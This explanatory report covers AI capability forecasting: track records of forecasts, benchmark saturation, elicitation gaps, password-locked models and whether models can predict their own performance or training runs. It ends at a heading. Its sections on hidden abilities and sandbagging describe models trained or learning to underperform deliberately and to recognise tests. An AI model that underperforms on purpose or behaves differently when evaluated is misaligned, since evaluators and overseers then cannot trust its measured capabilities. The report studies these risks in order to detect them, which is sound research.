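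Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined one of the institute's panels in August 2025 and later scored both his own forecasts and other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these results, among others:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
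| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

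Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did, so the typical forecasts for the two test scores were even further off. By September 2026, models had passed the FrontierMath score that the institute's experts had expected for 2030.

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The question used the Millennium Prize problems as an example. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, 28 years ahead of the median answer. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in maths. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

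By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. A plausible reason is that superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about politics, where things usually change less than people expect. Predicting little change works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

The record is not quite as bad as the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open maths problem are related. All three depended on how well reinforcement learning would work for problems with checkable answers, so a forecaster who misjudged this would get all three wrong. Second, early scoring finds more underestimates than overestimates. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have turned out too low, but one that looked too high might still come true by December.

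Forecasters did get something right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there was none.

### Who was too optimistic?

Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted would take six months usually took six to eighteen. An error of up to a year is large for a six-month forecast, but small compared with the researchers' 28 years.

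*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress accelerates, also predicted faster progress than occurred on several measures. One commenter in the discussion that tdo started noted that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another noted that its fastest curve reached a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025, whereas models reached only three hours, in April 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

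Some people expected a jump in 2025 that didn't come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that much more reinforcement learning might push METR's time horizon to eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 also looks too high, though it hadn't resolved when he wrote.

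### Why most forecasts were too low

The biggest single cause was the new training method behind reasoning models, which changed the rate of progress in 2024. For a year or more, forecasters couldn't tell whether the change would last, and many compromised. Todd, for example, often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes doing much the same. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by November the best models had horizons of about a work week, near the top of her range. Choosing a forecast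 between the two trends was reasonable given the evidence she had, but it meant her forecast would be too low if the faster trend continued.

More data would have helped settle which trend was right, but record-setting models are rare by definition. With 17 data points over four years, forecasters need several new releases to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model. The same problem applies to OpenAI's loss trend, which broke in 2026.

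Forecasters also misread low scores. People who design a new test choose problems that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is of little use. Scores therefore start at the flat bottom of the S-curve. Suppose the odds of success rise eightfold each year. A score of 2% would then rise to 14% after one year, 57% after two and 91% after three. Someone who extended the first year's gain of 12 points would predict 26% for the second year, less than half the true figure. Todd admits to this mistake, saying he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Popular tests also give developers a target to train towards, which makes early scores an even worse guide.

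Forecasts become hard to score when models near the maximum score on a test. A model at 94% on FrontierMath has almost no room to improve, so the test can barely distinguish it from a much better one. The same thing happened to METR's January tasks. Cotra reports a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few were long enough to show its limit. The low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would be far ahead of every trend in METR's data. Tests are least useful for telling which trend is right when models are improving fastest.

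### Do benchmarks overstate practical ability?

Some critics think forecasters give too much weight to test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared trend-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the horizon inferred from a model's ECI score was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so the gap widened.

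METR's own results are consistent with this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. The November 2026 update included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

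A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, practical ability would be less than two years behind the benchmarks. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay will be longer. The ratio is also uncertain, because it compares observed work with a horizon inferred from another index, and METR's measurements of long horizons are imprecise. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a separate trend for real work.

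The critics are right that a forty-hour horizon doesn't show that an AI can replace an employee for a week. But this doesn't explain why the forecasts for the three tests in Todd's table were too low, because forecasters underestimated the test results themselves. There were also surprises outside the tests. Revenue and the share of work done with AI help both exceeded the typical forecast, and a proof of a famous conjecture is useful to mathematicians regardless of the time horizon of the AI that produced it.

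How the gap matters for safety policy depends on the danger. Finding software flaws is much like the benchmark tasks, since an attacker can check automatically whether an attack works, so METR-style trends may be a fair guide to it. They are a worse guide to dangers that depend on long projects with unclear goals and slow feedback, where Naam's much shorter horizons are probably more accurate.

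## Could an ability already be there without having been drawn out?

A model's test scores can understate what it can do, even when they overstate how useful it is at work. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are both based on scores obtained with particular prompts, tools and budgets. Evaluators try only a few of the reasonable ways to use a model, so each score is a lower bound on the model's capability, unless luck or memorised test questions have inflated it. The difference between a model's score and its capability is called the elicitation gap.

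Even the number of tokens a model is allowed to use affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 and 2026 far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, going from the usual 1 million tokens per attempt to 10 million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though this was tested on only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, which test software engineering and medical advice, rose by only 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

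Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A forecaster who tracks scores at a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate how fast capability is rising. But the scores were also higher because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right. Most scores fell when they counted only the first or last submission.

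### Better scores from the same model

The lower bound can also rise long after training, when somebody finds a better way to use the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to measure such improvements on a single scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Like the multiplier in effective compute, it is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to reach the same score without the improvement.

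Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20. Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing cost per answer |
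|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| An agent program called LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80× |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

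These numbers are easy to misread. The gain of 3,900 in the InstructGPT row is for one kind of task, and doesn't make the model as good overall as one trained with 3,900 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues drew their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also didn't know how the gains combine, so the numbers shouldn't be multiplied together. The low costs still matter for safety, because many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one. The paper therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which safeguards start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

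In 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to reasoning training, the method behind the acceleration of 2024. It fitted an S-curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1, although o1 had probably used less than 20% more than GPT-4o. Across several models and tests, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

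A forecaster who looked only at pretraining compute would have missed most of that gain. The estimate is rough because outsiders had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also combines the effects of the new training and of letting the model think for longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to each. About 10% of the tests it examined showed no improvement.

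Estimates that also include gains from better pretraining are just as rough. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Evaluators could try to draw out hidden abilities by working harder on each model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. Evaluators can prompt a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Prompting takes less work because the same model can be used for many tests, but it can miss abilities that no one has found the right prompt for. Fine-tuning is more thorough, but it may teach the model an ability it didn't already have.

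Even a prompt can supply a capability instead of drawing it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *possesses* a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

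Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line for training by asking what the base model could already produce with a realistic number of tries. Their argument uses a standard form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then the ideal result of training is

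new odds of success = old odds × e^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is small enough that the odds rise a thousandfold. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 tries will now succeed half the time, which looks like a new ability but is an old one made reliable. A model that succeeded once in a million tries will reach only 0.1%, and one with no chance of success will stay at zero.

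By this standard, some of the progress from reasoning models may have been elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues in which pretrained models, given enough tries per problem, solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. If this holds widely, forecasters could have got an early look at what reasoning models would do by sampling ordinary models many times, but only on problems where a program could check the answers. Li and Liu also note that training creates new abilities when it brings in information or search that takes a model beyond its original reach, so knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell whether an ability was drawn out or created.

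A model's abilities can also depend on the program around it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether training could replace scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Models trained to work without scaffolds did not quite match models of the same size that used them, but larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. Fine-tuning a model is therefore no substitute for testing it with good scaffolds, at least on the tasks studied.

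### Hidden on purpose

Researchers can't easily tell how well elicitation works if they don't know what hidden abilities a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

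Fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths. MMLU's multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one area of maths also recovered hidden performance in the others. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number, and models trained on answers from a weaker model often stayed well below their hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities using examples written by an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from those tests.

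Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming but did worse on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer for training to reward.

Relying on prompting alone is even riskier. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested several techniques for drawing out abilities that had been hidden in models in different ways. According to the researchers' summary, good prompts recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task with their new kind of locked model.

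These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model before locking it, so the behaviour may have been easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. An ability that a model picked up by accident in pretraining could be harder to elicit than the behaviour in either kind of locked model.

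### How little it takes

When very little training brings out an ability, that is one sign it was already there. In 2025 Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues measured this by counting how many of a model's parameters they had to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. These are tiny fractions of models with billions of parameters, but the result doesn't show how much data the training needed.

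Later work measured the information that a model takes from the data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

EDL = Σ (loss on each new example before training on it − final loss on unseen examples).

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2.0 on a task and end at 0.3. The first reaches 0.3 after a single example, so its EDL is 1.7. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 850. Although their losses match before and after training, the first model almost certainly had the ability already, or nearly had it.

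*Bits That Count* tested the idea on arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only one example. The researchers varied whether a model had relevant prior knowledge and found that these results depended on it.

The measure depends on the training method, and a model that quickly learns the expected format of an answer can look as if it had the ability all along. Evaluators also need examples of the task and have to fine-tune the model before they can calculate the measure. But for safety, the amount of data may matter more than whether training revealed the ability or taught it. If ten examples are enough to make a model dangerous, the distinction makes little difference to an attacker.

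### Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to predict when models would start to succeed at a task on which all available models scored no better than chance. When they fine-tuned models on such a task, scores began to rise at a smaller scale than with prompting alone. With more fine-tuning data, scores began to rise in even weaker models.

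They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises,

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is the slope of the rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The forecast took four steps:

1. Take many checkpoints of a small model that still scores at chance when prompted.
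2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of data and record the scores.
3. Fit both formulas to those scores together.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. E(D) is then the predicted loss at which an ordinary, prompted model will begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tried this on the OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with models of 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. They then removed the best checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked:

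| Task | Subject | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9× |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9× |

These were backtests, and two details make them less impressive. On GSM8K, one of the earlier forecasts failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded. Three of the small GSM8K checkpoints had just passed the point of emergence, though they still scored under 3%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists the short range as the method's main limitation. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a factor of 1,000, but it covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

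Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast. Llama 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters solved almost none of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The team predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, if Meta kept training on the same kind of data. They couldn't check this. They expected success to begin at a loss only 0.15 below the largest model's, so an error of 0.1, which they would have counted as a successful forecast, is two thirds of that gap.

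Chance limits how precise any such forecast can be. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs for each model size, with only the random starting point differing between them. A simple ability, continuing a repeated sequence, appeared at different times in different runs and never appeared in some small models. Larger models learned it earlier on average. A forecast for one planned model should therefore be a range, even if the law behind it is exactly right.

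### Forecasting an ability or producing it early?

Snell and colleagues forecast when a model will solve school maths problems *with prompting alone*, which might be exactly what a company planning a product wants to know. But it is odd to say that the ability still lies in the future once a fine-tuned small model can solve these problems. If capability includes what a model can do after reasonable fine-tuning, the important threshold comes earlier, and the small model may already have crossed it.

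Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought, or it might uncover an ability already present. The smallest datasets they could use often had a few hundred examples, far more than the single example that unlocked many of Greenblatt's models. This could mean that their models were learning something new, or that natural abilities are harder to draw out than ones researchers have hidden. The forecast may work in either case, because it depends only on the threshold moving in a regular way.

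The method is awkward to use for dangerous abilities. To forecast when models will be able to help design a biological weapon, a developer would have to collect good examples of that work and train models on them. If the method worked, some of those models would then have the ability. This is an extreme form of reflexivity, because the test itself creates the danger. A developer could instead use a harmless task that needs similar skills, but would have to show that the two abilities appear at the same scale.

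### The best that anyone has managed

Another approach avoids the question of what each model is hiding and looks at the best results people have obtained from a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that the researchers tested themselves, mostly fine-tuned versions of openly available models. For each of six tests, they fitted the curve

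q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, H is its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. They chose the curve so that 98% of models would score below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reached 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 42% on GPQA.

The elicitation gap varied a lot between subjects. Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on maths and instruction following. More compute also raised the best post-trained score more consistently than it did base models' scores. The score people can eventually get from a model may therefore be a better target for forecasting than its score straight after pretraining.

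To test whether the curves last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because it allows twice as many models as expected to exceed the curve. Over all six tests, the curves had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. Each test covered only amounts of compute that had already appeared in the earlier period, so it checked whether the curve was stable over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

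Maths was an exception to this pattern. The best score to expect from a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Anyone who had treated an early curve as a limit on small models' mathematical ability would have been badly wrong. The curves describe what people have achieved with known methods, so they too are lower bounds, and new training methods can push scores above them.

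### When a model holds back

All of this assumes that low scores come from poor methods or bad luck, but a model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly in an auditor's tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions during tests. A capable model might also learn, without anyone intending it, to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

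If a model deliberately underperformed, its score would still be a lower bound on its capability, but it could be far too low, and repeating the test or allowing more tokens might not help. This is especially harmful to forecasts because underperformance could increase with ability. Suppose four successive models could score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on a test of hacking, but the last two recognise the test and deliberately score only 55%. The recorded scores would be 40%, 55%, 55% and 55%, and a forecaster would reasonably conclude that progress had stopped.

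Fine-tuning is the most promising way to draw out a hidden ability. In the password experiments, it recovered performance that the models had been trained to hide. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who try to block fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also fails if a model never shows the ability, because there is nothing to reward. The remaining option is to train on good examples, but people may be unable to write them once a model is better at the task than they are.

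## Can a model predict its own performance after further training?

Once a model is better at a task than the people testing it, they may be tempted to ask it what it can do, or what it will be able to do after its next round of training. An answer would cost almost nothing and would arrive before anyone had paid for the training. But discussions of whether models can predict themselves often mix up three tasks:

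- predicting present success, where a model estimates its chance of solving a problem it is about to try;
- predicting how some training run will go, usually a run that trains a different model;
- predicting its own later self, where a model estimates what it will be able to do after training has changed its weights.

Researchers have studied the first two tasks repeatedly but have hardly studied the third. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models how further training would change them, but asked only about misbehaviour, not ability. No one seems to have published an experiment in which they asked a model to forecast its test scores after further training, then trained it and checked the forecast.

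### Does a model know what it can do now?

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate, before answering a factual question, the chance that they would get it right. They also tested whether models predicted their own knowledge better than other models' knowledge. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of that comparison as mixed but generally positive.

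A model that expects to fail a hard question may only be recognising that the question is hard, which any other model could do, so its predictions about itself need to be compared with another model's predictions about it. Binder and colleagues built their study around this comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own answers, such as what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, or whether it would give an odd or even number. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama. Both models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

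On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. Each model therefore seems to have had some information about itself that the other could not learn from examples.

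That information was limited. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally works out the start of its reply and bases its answer on that, which would explain why it fails on long replies. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. A program is also a long reply, so these results give little reason to expect a model to have special knowledge of whether its code will run.

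In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. The researchers also measured how well the estimates separated solved tasks from failed ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Most models scored above 0.5, but more capable models tended to score higher only in the Claude family.

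In that experiment Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its estimate. They avoided this difficulty by using SWE-bench Verified, whose software bugs take many steps to fix, and asking for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

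Only some models learned from failure. In another experiment, a model could accept or decline nine jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was declining about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Both models decided sensibly given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high.

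Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to underperform deliberately. To reach a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it would otherwise get right, and an overconfident model will score noticeably below its target.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also overestimate their performance. *Blind Spots* reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of command-line tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Tmax-9B overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

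A developer could subtract a steady bias from a model's predictions, but has to test the model to measure the bias. The error also varied a lot between models, so nobody knows how much to subtract for a model that does not exist yet.

### Is the description about the model itself?

One shared estimate of 88% proves little, but it is what we would expect if models rate the task rather than themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) looked for this pattern across twelve model set-ups and nine tests, which covered exam performance, bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour. Each test had many conditions. For example, in one test they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, with each exam subject as a separate condition. They then collected predictions of these rates and calculated how closely the predictions tracked the measured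 rates.

The study's main strength is its controls, which ask for the same prediction without involving the model's knowledge of itself:

| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
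| The model, about itself | Its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate analyst model | The same results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No questions asked | 0.53 |

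Giving the model more information helped, but asking it about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be noise, so the safest conclusion is that a model does no worse when asked about AI in general. Its answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

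Models gave more favorable estimates when asked about themselves by name than when asked about AI agents in general. They put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower when a high rate would be harmful, and put it higher on exam questions, where a high rate is good. A dangerous ability is both an achievement and a harm, so it is unclear whether a model would overestimate or underestimate its own. Barkan and colleagues recommend repeating their experiments on dangerous tasks.

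Of the nine tests, the one on exam performance is closest to capability forecasting. Subjects that are hard for one model tend to be hard for all of them, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. A model therefore had very little opportunity to show self-knowledge. The average of other models' results gave a correlation of 0.83, so an outsider could predict the pattern across subjects well without asking the model. But a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, which a capability forecast has to predict. A new model could do worst in the same subjects as earlier models and still score 20 points higher in every subject.

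Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their results look so much worse than those of Binder and colleagues. A model works out the second character of a reply while replying, so training can teach it to report that character, but no single calculation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. If this explanation is right, training is less likely to teach models to forecast their own abilities, because a test score is also a rate across many questions.

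Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models that practised predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour got substantially better at it. The improvement carried over to tests in which researchers plant a hint and check whether it affects the answer. The researchers avoid calling this introspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that even capable models make measurable errors about themselves, and it also uses training to try to improve them.

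### Reading a training run from its first fifth

A model may have learned a lot about training even if it has learned little about itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, using 682 real training runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that 184 people had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, including the end of the run.

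The simplest possible forecast is that the curve will stay where it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare every forecast with one that repeats the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of repeating the last value).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and a negative skill means it was worse. If repeating the last value misses a run's later losses by 0.100 on average and a forecast misses them by 0.034, the error ratio is 0.34 and the skill is 0.66. To combine many runs, the researchers take the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a run where the forecast doubles the error cancels out a run where it halves the error.

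One study compared 11 language models with eight other methods. The best curve fitter was LC-PFN, a neural network that extends learning curves without using any text about the experiment.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning loss | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

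Across both kinds of loss curve, the best language model scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62. This small lead isn't surprising, since most of a smooth curve's path can be extrapolated from its early part. The language models' advantage was much larger on rewards, which are noisy. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on rewards with the description and code and 0.33 without them, so they accounted for a third of its lead. But skill at forecasting one kind of run is a poor guide to skill at another, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models on fine-tuning losses, scored −0.15 on rewards.

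Every method performed poorly on the public runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this to sparse records. When they removed points from the well-documented runs' curves to make them equally sparse, most of the difference in performance disappeared.

No method could reliably predict that a run was about to fail. The researchers mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones and asked each forecaster to tell them apart before the failure. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models reached an AUROC of 0.73. At 10% away, AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best practical monitor, a conventional statistical model that used only the curves, caught 41% of the failures. Language models given all the text caught 36%.

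When GPT-5.6 Sol also received the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. With only 17 runs to choose from, the matches were usually less close, and the improvement was about 10%, which could have been chance. The benefit did not depend on using a language model, since a curve-fitting network that received the same three curves reached a skill of 0.82, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

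Running the models as agents helped much less. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a programming environment and, in one version, a search engine. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed their forecasting skill by at most 0.11, sometimes for the worse.

The most impressive result came from an experiment in which the early loss curve didn't help. The researchers trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, which was the part the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark would have been right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. The change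 was fairly simple and froze part of the model early in training, so this does not show that language models can predict the effects of a new training method.

All of these forecasts were about a training run's loss or reward, and a developer would still have to use them to work out what the finished model can do. None of the language models was forecasting its own training.

### Forecasting an experiment nobody has run

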